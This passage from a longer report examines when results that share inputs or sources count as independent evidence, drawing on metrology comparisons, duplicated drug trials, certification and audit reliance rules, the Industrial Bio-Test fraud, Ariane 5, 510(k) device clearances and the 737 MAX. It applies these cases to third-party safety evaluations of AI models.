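Later reviews of the physical constants fitted all the measurements together and included the covariances between those with shared inputs. Suppose two results each have an uncertainty of 1 unit, made up of 0.8 from a shared input and 0.6 from the experiment itself. (Independent uncertainties add as squares, and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.) The average of the two results has an uncertainty of 0.91, because averaging reduces only the experiments' own part. A reviewer who treated the results as independent would calculate 0.71. However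 many such results the reviewer adds, the true uncertainty never falls below 0.8, which is why the effective number of independent results has a ceiling.

Results can also agree too well because experimenters know what answer to expect. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that measurements of the electron's charge after Millikan's were each a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right value. He thought that experimenters who got a number far above Millikan's looked for reasons it might be wrong, and looked less hard when their number was close to his. Feynman gave no figures, so his account is more useful as a warning than as evidence of what happened. If he was right, experimenters with separate equipment and data were still partly repeating Millikan's result.

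### What a chain to one standard can show

Measurement scientists deliberately rely on common sources. A shop's scales are accurate because somebody calibrated them with known weights, which a laboratory had compared with more accurate weights, and so on up to a national standard. A result has metrological traceability if a documented chain of calibrations like this connects it to a reference, with a stated uncertainty at each step.

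Suppose two laboratories measure the same quantity, whose true value is *T*, and both trace their instruments to a reference with an error *s*. Each also makes an error of its own, *a* for the first and *b* for the second, so their results are

*T* + *s* + *a* and *T* + *s* + *b*.

When we subtract one result from the other, *s* cancels, leaving only *a* − *b*. The laboratories can therefore compare their results closely even if the reference is wrong, which is what a buyer and a seller in different countries need. But when we average the results, all of *s* remains. Results traceable to a single source are therefore comparable but not independent, and close agreement between the two laboratories is no evidence that the reference is right.

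The kilogram is the clearest example. Until 2019 it was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder near Paris, and every chain of mass calibrations ended there. Laboratories can now establish the kilogram separately, from constants of nature. In a 2021 comparison, the weighted mean of their results was 0.0152 milligrams below the unit that BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, maintains with standards traceable to the old cylinder. The difference is only about 15 parts in a billion and about twice the mean's standard uncertainty of 0.0074 milligrams, so it could be partly chance. However, laboratories that traced their weights to the cylinder could never have found the difference by comparing those weights with each other.

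According to BIPM's list, six of the ten participants in the next comparison, in 2024, used Kibble balances, which weigh an object against an electromagnetic force, and one used a similar device called a joule balance. The other three used silicon spheres, whose mass they determined from the crystal. The countries will keep using an agreed average of such results until the responsible committee decides that the experiments agree well enough.

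### One laboratory, one vote?

In a key comparison, national measurement institutes measure the same object or quantity, and the organisers combine the results into a reference value. Each institute then gets a degree of equivalence, which is the difference between its result and the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that difference.

If one laboratory calibrates another's standard, both may report the same error. Suppose laboratories A, B and C each realize a unit independently. A's result is 6 units too high, while B and C are exactly right, so the average of the three is 2 units too high. Then D and E join, using standards that A calibrated. If they add no errors of their own, the five results are too high by 6, 0, 0, 6 and 6 units. The average error rises to 3.6 units, and the median error rises from 0 to 6. Statisticians often prefer the median because one bad result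 hardly affects it, but here A's error appears in three of the five results, so the correct results from B and C look like outliers.

There is no single rule on whether D and E should count. The general guidelines of the International Committee for Weights and Measures, CIPM (2021), leave the method of calculating the reference value to each comparison's protocol and don't mention institutes that get their traceability from another participant. Committees for particular quantities have gone further:

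- The committee for thermometry, CCT (2026), names "traceability through another participant" as an example of a substantive reason for setting a result aside. Its guide is advisory. A laboratory whose result the organisers leave out of the reference value still gets a degree of equivalence.
- For electrical measurements, CCEM's *Guidelines for Planning, Organizing, Conducting and Reporting Key, Supplementary and Pilot Comparisons* (2017) deals with the problem partly through selection. If a region puts forward too many institutes, it should choose among them partly by how independently they realize the quantity. The organisers must also take covariances into account when they calculate the reference value. But CCEM lists comparisons with "mutual dependencies" between institutes among those that still need guidance.
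- In a comparison of gas-flow measurements, all 11 laboratories reported independent chains to the SI, the international system of units. According to BIPM, the organisers used every result in the reference value.

The thermometry rule seems the best model because it separates two uses of D's result. The first is to show D's customers how closely its thermometers agree with everyone else's, which the degree of equivalence measures. The second is to help calculate the reference value, which is an estimate of the truth, but D's result adds no evidence to A's. The organisers can therefore publish D's result without including it in the reference value.

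CIPM also prevents an institute from gaining extra influence by taking part more than once. Regional comparisons link smaller institutes to the worldwide result but don't change the reference value, and each institute has only one degree of equivalence for each quantity. The committee for photometry, CCPR (2019), limits the weight of any laboratory that claims a very small uncertainty. By default, the cap is based on the average uncertainty of the more precise half of the participants, and a laboratory that claims a smaller uncertainty than that average gets no extra weight.

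Even an independent laboratory is compared with an average that includes its own result. With *n* laboratories and equal weights, a laboratory's distance from the average is (*n* − 1)/*n* of its distance from the average of the others. That is 80% with five laboratories and 50% with two. CCT therefore asks organisers to include the correlation between each result and the reference value when they calculate the uncertainty.

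Two other rules are relevant to Feynman's worry. When a result looks anomalous, CIPM has the organisers ask the institute to check for numerical errors without telling it the size or direction of the anomaly. If the institute finds no error, the result stands. CCPR lets participants raise their uncertainties after seeing one another's, but not lower them. AI evaluators who check their scores against the developer's published ones have no such protection.

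CCT also warns organisers not to discard a result just because it is far from the others, even if it fails a statistical test for outliers. They need a reason based on how the laboratory made the measurement. In the example above, a test based on distance alone could have excluded B and C. CCT adds that if all the results are too high, or all are too low, no statistical procedure can detect this from the data alone.

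### Nine drug trials in 23 reports

Doctors combine the results of separate clinical trials in a meta-analysis, which gives a more precise estimate of how well a drug works, provided that no patient is counted twice. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, tested the effect of double counting for ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery. They searched for every full report of a randomised trial and found 84 reports, covering 11,980 patients who had received the drug. But 23 of the reports contained all or part of the data from just nine trials. Removing the 14 duplicates left 70 trials and 8,645 patients.

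The duplicates made up 17% of the reports and 28% of the patients. Tramèr and colleagues say a careless reader would overestimate the evidence by these amounts, but these percentages are shares of the inflated totals. The literature appeared to contain 20% more trials and 39% more patients than it actually did.

The effect of duplication on estimated efficacy was easiest to measure for one common dose, which 19 original trials had compared with a placebo. Six duplicate reports came from three of those trials. The number needed to treat is how many patients must get the drug to prevent vomiting in one who would otherwise have vomited, so a lower number means a more effective drug.

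| Reports included | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|
| 16 trials published once | 9.5 |
| 3 trials published more than once, originals only | 3.9 |
| All 19 original reports | 6.4 |
| All 25 reports, including 6 duplicates | 4.9 |

Going from 6.4 to 4.9 is a 23% overestimate by Tramèr and colleagues' measure. In terms of patients helped, the figure rises from about 16 in every 100 in the original reports to about 20 in every 100 with the duplicates, an increase of roughly 31% before rounding.

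Counting the duplicated trials more than once changed the estimate because the trials with the best results were the ones published again. If they had been typical, the double counting would have made the estimate look more precise without changing it much. All 23 reports seem to have come from manufacturer-sponsored trials. The three duplicated trials were large and took place at several hospitals, so their better results may well have been genuine, but each trial should still have been counted only once.

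Double counting also makes a drug look safer. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. With 8,645 patients, the limit is about 1 in 2,900. Double counting raises the total to 11,980 and lowers the apparent limit to about 1 in 4,000, although no extra patients were observed.

The duplicates were hard to spot. Four pairs of reports on identical trials had no author in common, and one trial appeared in two languages. Other duplicates gave different patient numbers or a different anaesthetic. Tramèr and colleagues looked for matching results and then wrote to the authors, who confirmed duplication in five trials. The manufacturer confirmed a sixth, but its list of studies did not distinguish originals from duplicates. For two more trials, the authors never replied, and Tramèr and colleagues inferred duplication from the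 identical outcomes. Peer reviewers and a standard textbook's authors had missed the duplicates.

Tramèr and colleagues accept that a new analysis of an important trial, or a translation, can be valuable as long as it clearly refers to the original, so that reviewers can count the patients only once. The reference matters most when a report is only partly a copy. One of the ondansetron reports combined patients from an already duplicated trial with new ones. Leaving it out would lose the new patients, and including it would count the others again. To use only the new evidence, a reviewer would need to know which patients were new.

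## When do certifiers and financial auditors accept results they did not produce?

A reviewer can leave out a trial report found to be a duplicate, but certifiers and auditors usually have to decide whether somebody else's product test or check of the accounts is good enough to use. It may be the only result available, and repeating the work would be expensive.

Several professions have written rules for when to accept results someone else produced. The rules mostly cover the competence and honesty of whoever did the work. They deal less with whether a second assessor would make the same mistake, because their main purpose is to avoid duplicate work.

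### Test results that predate the application

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, requires a reviewer who took no part in evaluating the product to examine the results before the certifier decides whether to issue a certificate. The certifier can hire another laboratory to do the evaluation. It can even use the manufacturer's own laboratory, according to the clause text reproduced by IECEx, an international certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres. In that case, it must manage the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keep records that justify that confidence.

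Clause 7.4.5 covers evaluations completed before the manufacturer applied for certification. The certifier may rely on their results only if it "takes responsibility for the results" and satisfies itself that the evaluator was qualified. A test laboratory, for example, must meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for such laboratories, and its staff must be impartial.

ANAB's *Product Certification Accreditation Program*, guidance from a US body that accredits certifiers, explains that clause 7.4.5 doesn't apply when a certification scheme tells manufacturers to get their products evaluated before seeking certification. The certifier then has no responsibility for the evaluation. Somebody still has to review the results, and ANAB says that the reviewer needs full information about the evaluation, not just an existing certificate. ANAB also refuses to accept a supplier's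 own declaration that its product meets a standard as a substitute for evaluation results, because users would mistake the declaration for certification.

A certifier can therefore issue a certificate without testing anything. According to European Accreditation, a committee of the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditors, decided that a certifier could be accredited even if it only reviewed other people's evaluations and made the final decision. Such a certificate comes from a real third party, but that party contributes the same thing as the auditor who read the developer's records on Model A.

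A certifier that skips some work because of a certificate it has already granted must refer to that certificate in its records. Those records may not be public, so readers may not be able to tell that the certifier skipped anything.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires more disclosure in test reports. In the text that IECEx reproduces, the report must include "clear identification when results are from external providers", unless the laboratory has valid reasons to omit it. The laboratory must also identify any data the customer supplied, and add a disclaimer if those data could affect the validity of the results. If the customer supplied the sample, the report must state that the results apply to the sample as received. An outside laboratory that tests whichever version of a model the developer sends could sensibly use the same wording.

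ISO/IEC 17065 is being revised. The German standards body DIN (2026) lists a final draft open for comment until 28 October 2026. DAkkS's *Upcoming publication of the revised accreditation standards*, a notice from Germany's national accreditor, describes the amendments as limited. The summary of an earlier draft in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012/prA1* (2025) is mostly about terminology and risk management, so the approach to earlier results may well stay the same.

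### When the manufacturer runs the test

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires some kinds of workplace equipment to be certified by approved laboratories. When it reassessed two of the oldest laboratories, UL and FMRC, in 1993 and 1994, it found that they had long accepted test data from other organisations. Some of their procedures were more than thirty years old. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995) set out which of these practices were acceptable and what controls each needed.

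OSHA thought a laboratory could be independent without doing all its own testing. It wanted the "analytical and decision making processes" to belong to an organisation with no financial ties to manufacturers, vendors or users. A manufacturer could therefore run a test, as long as the laboratory judged the results.

| What the approved laboratory accepted | Main controls in 1995 |
|---|---|
| Tests by another independent laboratory | Assess that laboratory for each type of product, and review every package of test data |
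| An independent laboratory's judgement that a product met the standard | The same, plus a trial period with witnessed evaluations and comparisons between the laboratories |
| Tests that its own staff watched elsewhere | Train the staff for each type of product, and use them to assess the test site |
| A manufacturer's tests | A trial period with witnessed tests and duplicate testing, then annual site visits and random retests |
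| A manufacturer's judgement that its product met the standard | Evidence of sustained good testing, and no sale until the laboratory had verified the data and agreed |
| A manufacturer's minor changes to a certified product | A clear definition of "minor", and a review of the report on every change |
| Evaluations from certifiers in an international exchange scheme | A physical evaluation of each product, and a check that the tests covered US requirements |

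The controls were strictest where the tester had an interest in the result. Most of them involved checking people and paperwork, but for manufacturers' data the approved laboratory also had to repeat some of the tests. If a manufacturer has falsified 5% of its test reports and the laboratory retests 20 products chosen at random, the chance that at least one has a false report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 60 retests it is 95%. Retesting also exposes faults in the manufacturer's equipment, but not in the test standard, because the manufacturer and the laboratory both follow it.

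OSHA also required a laboratory to be recognized for a test before it could accept another party's results from that test. By the same standard, an auditor that couldn't run a biology evaluation of an AI model shouldn't accept one from the developer.

Whatever the controls, manufacturers could not certify their own products, and laboratories could not accept manufacturers' test data on equipment for hazardous locations, such as places with flammable gas. That data was excluded because many of the tests involved subjective analysis and were much more complex than ordinary ones. Safety evaluations of AI models seem closer to the hazardous-location tests than to ordinary ones, because a developer's stake in the result can affect both the elicitation and the grading.

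A notice in the Federal Register (1995) later that year shows how UL applied the rules. UL assessed each outside laboratory separately for each product category or standard, so a laboratory qualified to test switches wasn't automatically qualified to test motors. It also reassessed the laboratories regularly.

### Two firms on one audit report

The accounts of a large company combine those of its subsidiaries, and a different accounting firm may have audited some of them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gives the lead auditor two ways to use the other firm's work.

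Usually the lead auditor supervises the other firm and takes responsibility for the whole audit. According to *PCAOB amends requirements for audits involving other auditors*, a summary by the accounting firm RSM, the lead auditor must look into the other auditors' knowledge, skill and independence, and tell them in writing about the risks of misstatement it has identified at their location. This is good supervision, but both firms then start from the lead auditor's list of risks, so the other firm may overlook any risk the lead auditor missed.

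The lead auditor can instead divide responsibility with the other firm and not supervise its work, though CPA Practice Advisor (2022) reports that this is uncommon. Under PCAOB's *AS 1206*, the lead auditor must first get a written statement that the other firm is independent and properly licensed, and establish that the firm knows the relevant rules. The other firm must also have stated that it followed PCAOB standards. If the lead auditor doubts the other firm's qualifications or its audit, it can audit the subsidiary itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

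The lead auditor's report must name the other firm and disclose how much of the accounts that firm audited, for example as a percentage of total assets. In the PCAOB's model report, the opinion on the subsidiary's figures is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC".

Suppose the group has assets of $10 billion and Firm ABC audited a subsidiary with $3 billion. Two firms appear in the report, but each audited a different part of the accounts, so nobody has checked the subsidiary's $3 billion twice. The lead auditor makes sure that somebody tests how the subsidiary's accounts fit into the group's, including transactions between the companies, but this does not repeat the subsidiary's audit.

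PCAOB's model report makes this arrangement unusually clear and doesn't present it as a defect. An earlier PCAOB standard, *AS 1205*, stated explicitly that naming the other auditor was not a qualification of the opinion. The current rules replaced that standard for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024 (Center for Audit Quality, 2024).

Under ISA 600, the international standard on group audits, the group auditor is responsible for the whole opinion, and its report normally may not mention the other firms that did part of the work. Investors therefore know who is responsible but not who checked what. A standard-setter for AI audits could give readers both kinds of information by holding one assessor responsible for the conclusion and requiring that assessor to list whose tests it used.

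Lead auditors don't always follow the rules on using other firms' work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* reports continuing shortcomings in how they plan, supervise and evaluate that work. In some cases, a lead auditor had used an affiliated firm for a substantial part of the audit even though that firm had never registered with the PCAOB.

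### Last year's evidence

Auditors can also reuse their own earlier work. Companies have internal controls to prevent errors and fraud, such as a rule that two people must approve every payment. An auditor who tested such a control last year may not want to test it again this year. ISA 330, the international standard that covers this, has several national versions.

In the Indian version, which TaxGuru reproduces, the auditor must first find out whether the control has changed, by asking the company's staff and also observing the control or inspecting documents. AUASB's *ASA 330 The Auditor's Procedures in Response to Assessed Risks* (2006), an Australian version, similarly requires the auditor to establish in the current period that the old evidence is still relevant.

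If the control has changed in a way that matters, the auditor has to test it again. Under ISA 330's guidance, for example, last year's evidence is probably still relevant if a company's software can now produce an extra report, but it is no longer relevant if the software now calculates or collects data differently.

Even if nothing has changed, the auditor must test the control at least once in every third audit. A control that passed in 2024 can go untested in 2025 and 2026, but the auditor must test it again in 2027. The auditor must also test some controls every year, so that a company never goes two years without tests.

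An auditor who wants to rely on controls over a significant risk must test them in the current year instead of using tests from earlier years.

The time limit is useful because auditors sometimes miss a change. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a control stops working without anyone noticing. The chance that it still works is 90% one year after a successful test and 81% after two years. If the yearly chance of an unnoticed failure were 40%, the chance that the control still works would fall to 36% after two years, and a three-audit cycle would be far too long. The right interval depends on how fast the thing being audited changes. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when one of their key assumptions no longer holds, which avoids choosing a number of years.

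Under ISA 330, auditors can rely much less on old evidence about the accounts themselves than on old evidence about controls. Last year's confirmation of a bank balance usually provides little or no evidence for this year's audit, because the balance will have changed even if the controls haven't.

### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Regulators of drugs and pesticides rely heavily on safety studies that manufacturers pay for. In the 1970s, many American manufacturers used Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois company that was among the country's largest testing laboratories. In 1976, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration became suspicious of one of its rat studies. Investigators then found invented data and animals that had died and been replaced without any record. US and Canadian regulators reviewed the laboratory's pesticide studies and found most of those they examined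 invalid. A jury convicted three of its former managers of fraud in 1983.

Industrial Bio-Test was not part of the companies whose products it tested, although it depended on them for business. Using an outside laboratory did not protect regulators from fraud. The fraud also affected many products at once, because the same laboratory had produced safety studies on dozens of pesticides from several manufacturers. A regulator who saw those studies might have thought any failures in them would be unrelated.

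Governments responded with rules known as good laboratory practice. A laboratory must write a plan before each study, put one named person in charge of the study, and keep the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened. Its quality-assurance staff may not check studies they worked on. Government inspectors visit the laboratories and audit some of their studies.

These rules let countries share test results. In 1981, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical under the OECD's test guidelines and good laboratory practice, the other members have to accept the data when they assess that chemical. The manufacturer doesn't need to repeat the study in every country, which saves money and many animals' lives.

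Governments must accept the data but may still disagree about whether the chemical is safe enough to sell. Good laboratory practice does not require an outside laboratory, so a manufacturer can test its own chemical if it follows the rules and allows inspections.

Good laboratory practice gives regulators reason to believe that a study took place as reported, but not that it used the right test. If an OECD guideline calls for a kind of animal that is insensitive to a chemical, an honest laboratory will report that the chemical is harmless, and every member country will accept the data.

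### Certificates for changed software

Unlike a chemical, software keeps changing after it is tested. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Each certificate applies to a particular version of a product, so if the developer fixes a bug a week later, the new version is not certified.

The developer can ask to extend the certificate, using an impact analysis that describes each change and its effect on the evidence from the original evaluation. The certification authority then decides whether the changes are minor or major. For minor changes, it can extend the certificate without sending the product back to an evaluation laboratory, although it expects the developer to have done its own testing. Major changes require a new evaluation, but the laboratory can reuse earlier results for the parts of the product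 that the changes didn't affect.

This arrangement relies on the developer to describe what it changed, and a small change to a program can have large effects. Regulators of medical devices and generic drugs also have to decide when evidence about one product applies to another.

Extending a certificate doesn't show that the product can resist attacks discovered since the original evaluation. Unchanged software can become less secure as attackers learn more. Similarly, users may find better ways to bring out an AI model's dangerous abilities after the evaluators have finished. Checking for changes in the product would miss this, which is a reason for certificates to expire even if the product stays the same.

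### Reliance and recognition

A small medicines regulator may not be able to assess every new vaccine from scratch. In its 2021 guidance on good reliance practices, the World Health Organization distinguishes two ways such a regulator can use another regulator's work.

Reliance means giving significant weight to another regulator's assessment while making one's own decision. For example, a regulator might read a larger agency's report on a vaccine and then consider whether the benefits would be the same in its own population, where the disease may be more or less common. The relying regulator remains responsible for its decision, even if it did none of the analysis.

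Recognition means accepting the other regulator's decision. A regulator should first have evidence that the other's requirements are sufficient to meet its own. Recognition may be one-sided or part of an agreement in which each country accepts the other's decisions. Under either approach, the regulator needs to know that the vaccine it is approving is essentially the one the other agency assessed.

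If a regulator recognises foreign decisions automatically, its approval is in effect a copy of the foreign approval. A regulator that reads the assessment critically might notice a mistake in the reasoning, so its approval adds a little evidence. It will probably not notice missing patients or invented results unless it also sees the underlying data. A refusal by the second regulator is much more informative than an approval, because it cannot be a copy of the first regulator's approval.

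### The rules compared

| Situation | Who did the work | What the user checks | Who is answerable | When the result expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product certification using earlier test results | A laboratory, before the application | The laboratory's competence and impartiality, and the full results | The certifier | No limit in the clause; the certification scheme may set one |
| Workplace equipment, using a manufacturer's tests (1995 rules) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's facilities and data, with random retests | The approved laboratory | No fixed date; at least annual site evaluations |
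| US group audit with divided responsibility | Another accounting firm | The firm's independence, licence and knowledge of the rules | Each firm for its own part | It covers only the stated period |
| Tests of controls from a previous audit | Usually the same auditor | Whether the control has changed | The current auditor | After a relevant change, or by the third audit after the test; not usable for significant risks |
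| Extended Common Criteria certificate | The original evaluation laboratory, with the developer describing the changes | Whether the changes are minor | The certification authority | After a major change, or when the certificate ends |
| OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data | A laboratory in any participating country | Compliance with the test guidelines and good laboratory practice | Each government for its own decision | No general limit |
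| Reliance on another medicines regulator | The other regulator | The other regulator's assessment, and that the product is the same | The relying regulator | Up to the relying regulator |
| Recognition of another regulator's decision | The other regulator | That the other's requirements are sufficient, and that the product is the same | The recognising regulator for its own approval | Depends on the terms of recognition |

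A certifier that takes full responsibility for a manufacturer's test has a reason to check it carefully, but the result still comes from the manufacturer.

### Accepting a result and counting it again

An auditor can accept a result as valid without counting it as a second result. Checks on the laboratory make the original result more reliable, and we can calculate by how much.

In the earlier example, a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. Suppose there is also a chance *u* that the laboratory is unreliable and reports a pass whatever the model does. The earlier formula for a report that may be a copy then applies, with *u* in place of *c*. If *u* is 20%, the likelihood ratio of a reported pass is 0.92/0.44, or about 2.1. If an auditor's checks on the laboratory, its records and its staff reduce *u* to 5%, the ratio rises to about 2.7. Even perfect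 checks could not raise it above 3, the ratio for one properly run test.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, laboratory unchecked (*u* = 20%) | 2.1 | 68% |
| One pass, laboratory checked (*u* = 5%) | 2.7 | 73% |
| One pass, laboratory certainly reliable | 3.0 | 75% |
| Passes from two independent tests, neither laboratory checked | 4.4 | 81% |
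| Passes from two independent tests, both laboratories checked | 7.3 | 88% |

With these figures, a second independent test is worth more than perfect checks on the first, even if nobody has checked either laboratory. But if laboratories are often unreliable, with *u* above about 34%, one test from a laboratory that is certainly reliable is worth more than two from unchecked ones. At 50%, the single reliable test gives a probability of 75%, and the two unchecked tests give 68%. Regulators were therefore right, after a scandal like Industrial Bio-Test, to begin by inspecting laboratories instead of just asking for more studies.

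Some checks produce new evidence. OSHA's approved laboratories had to retest random samples of manufacturers' products, and an auditor could count those retests as reruns, although they used the same test standard. Reading the original records, confirming a laboratory's qualifications or signing the final certificate would not add to the number of tests.

A certifier could follow every rule in clause 7.4.5 and accept the developer's score of 30% for Model A. It would be allowed to use that score when deciding whether to certify the model, and would be responsible if the score was wrong. But if a regulator required two independent evaluations before release, the developer would still have only one.

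## What happened when approval was carried over to a changed product?

Common Criteria authorities will extend a certificate to software that has changed slightly. Engineers and regulators make similar decisions about rockets, aircraft, implants and drugs. The earlier approval usually deserves some weight, because most of the product is the same. But somebody has to judge whether the change affects the evidence for the approval.

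A small new test aimed at the change can show whether the original results still apply to the changed product. This is called bridging evidence, and it costs much less than repeating the original work. Makers of generic drugs normally have to provide it, but the engineers of Ariane 5 did not produce it, although they could have.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about half a minute after lift-off, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the accident to software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4.

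The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the data to the main computer. One function aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it served no purpose. On earlier Ariane rockets, this extra running time had let engineers restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature. Its engineers kept it for commonality with the earlier rockets, and the board presumed they saw no reason to change software that worked.

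The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer. The largest value a 16-bit integer can hold is 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to convert. The software registered an error and, as its specification required, shut down the unit's processor.

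The rocket carried a backup unit with identical hardware and software, which had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed primary unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had already looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that those variables were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anybody had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

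That omission also weakened the tests. The supplier's environmental tests of the unit were rigorous and went beyond what Ariane 5 required, but the supplier never tested the unit on Ariane 5's flight path. Other engineers later simulated the whole flight many times, but they used a software model in place of the real unit, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified. The board accepted the engineers' reasons as technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that the unit's own qualification, or its earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated it for Ariane 5.

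Engineers could have tested the unit by feeding it simulated signals for the predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. According to the board, this test would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident did reproduce it.

More Ariane 4 flights would not have shown whether the software was safe on Ariane 5. If a component has worked on 60 flights out of 60, the rule used earlier for drug trials puts its failure rate below about 5%, but only for flights like those 60, and the same software would have failed every time on Ariane 5's trajectory.

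The board wanted suppliers to declare any limits on how their equipment could be used, which would have shown that the unit was unsuitable for the new trajectory. It also wanted reviewers to examine the substance of an argument instead of checking that somebody had verified it. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics and to make successive tests deliberately overlap. Previously, each stage covered only what the one before it could not, so nobody was likely to notice a gap in an earlier stage.

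### Hips and mesh

In the United States, a manufacturer can bring many medical devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the device, according to *Trends in Urogynecology*. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, but it can use different technology if the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can ask for clinical data but doesn't for most devices.

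The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. A chain of these comparisons can go back to devices that were on sale before the present system began in 1976 and that no regulator had reviewed for safety.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one such line of predicates for the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy. The line went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, among them 15 femoral heads and sleeves (the ball side of the joint) and 52 acetabular components (the socket side). Many devices cleared this way have predicates that nobody assessed for safety and effectiveness, and Ardaugh and colleagues add that some of those predicates had gone out of use because of poor clinical results.

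The FDA's review of the ASR XL focused on three features: a porous surface for bone to grow into, a metal ball moving against a metal socket, and unusually large balls, 57 to 63 millimetres across. No earlier hip implant had combined all three, but the review compared selected features with those of earlier devices. This is a weak way to assess a joint, because evidence about each feature separately can't show how they behave together. The size of the ball, for example, can affect how the metal surfaces wear.

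Many patients needed a second operation to replace the implant, and DePuy recalled it in 2010. RAPS's *Regulatory Loophole Allowing Unsafe Devices* quotes Ardaugh and colleagues as saying that the high rate of these operations was evident after nine months in Australia's national joint replacement register, and that a clinical trial might have found it.

Whether a trial would detect the problem depends on its size. Suppose 3% of patients with an ordinary hip implant need a second operation within two years, compared with 6% of those with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow about 750 patients in each group for two years. A quick study of 50 patients would probably miss it. A register can include far more patients at little extra cost, but it reveals the problem only after many patients have received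 the device.

In 1985, the FDA cleared Mersilene, a surgical mesh meant for hernias. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, nobody had tested it in the pelvic floor, yet it served as the predicate for the ProteGen sling, which the FDA cleared for use there in 1996. Another 61 devices ultimately owed their clearance to these two products. A search of the records found no clinical-trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. The first randomised trials appeared one to 14 years later, with a median of five years.

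*Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* describes how the ProteGen mesh left the market as complications increased, including cases where it wore through the vaginal wall. By then, the FDA had cleared other meshes based on ProteGen's clearance, and the withdrawal did not cancel their clearances.

When trials did take place, they showed that mesh could work as intended. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* reports a trial of 389 women whose organs had dropped against the vaginal wall. A year later, treatment had succeeded in 61% of those with mesh and 35% of those with conventional surgery. But the women with mesh had more bladder perforations, bleeding and other complications. A later review of several trials found that about 8% of women with mesh needed another operation because the mesh had become exposed.

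In guidance from 1999, the FDA asked manufacturers for the strength of their mesh under tension and pressure. Strength matters for holding organs in place, but the harm came from a different property, so a mesh could pass both tests and still damage the tissue around it.

In 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study the safety of meshes already on sale. Of its 119 orders, 79 ended with the manufacturer taking the product off the market and 26 with a change in its intended use. Five years later, only seven studies, covering 11 of the orders, were recruiting patients, and none had reported results. The FDA moved transvaginal mesh for prolapse into its highest risk class in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it.

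### Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX by amending the certificate of the previous generation, the 737 NG. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show that the changed parts of the aircraft, and any parts affected by the changes, met the applicable safety rules, but it did not have to reassess the rest. An aircraft can also change after its safety assessment but before its approval.

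One change was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for steadily tightening turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests in 2016 to improve handling near a stall. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports that Boeing also raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, well above the figure in the original safety assessment.

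The most detailed account of that assessment is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Boeing had analysed Revision C of the requirements for the MCAS software, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The review team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

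Boeing didn't update the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case and thought adding low speeds required no revision. It also thought that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the stabiliser after each. Its engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker version of the 767 already had it. The reviewers thought the two versions of MCAS differed enough that Boeing should have brought the new one to the FAA's attention.

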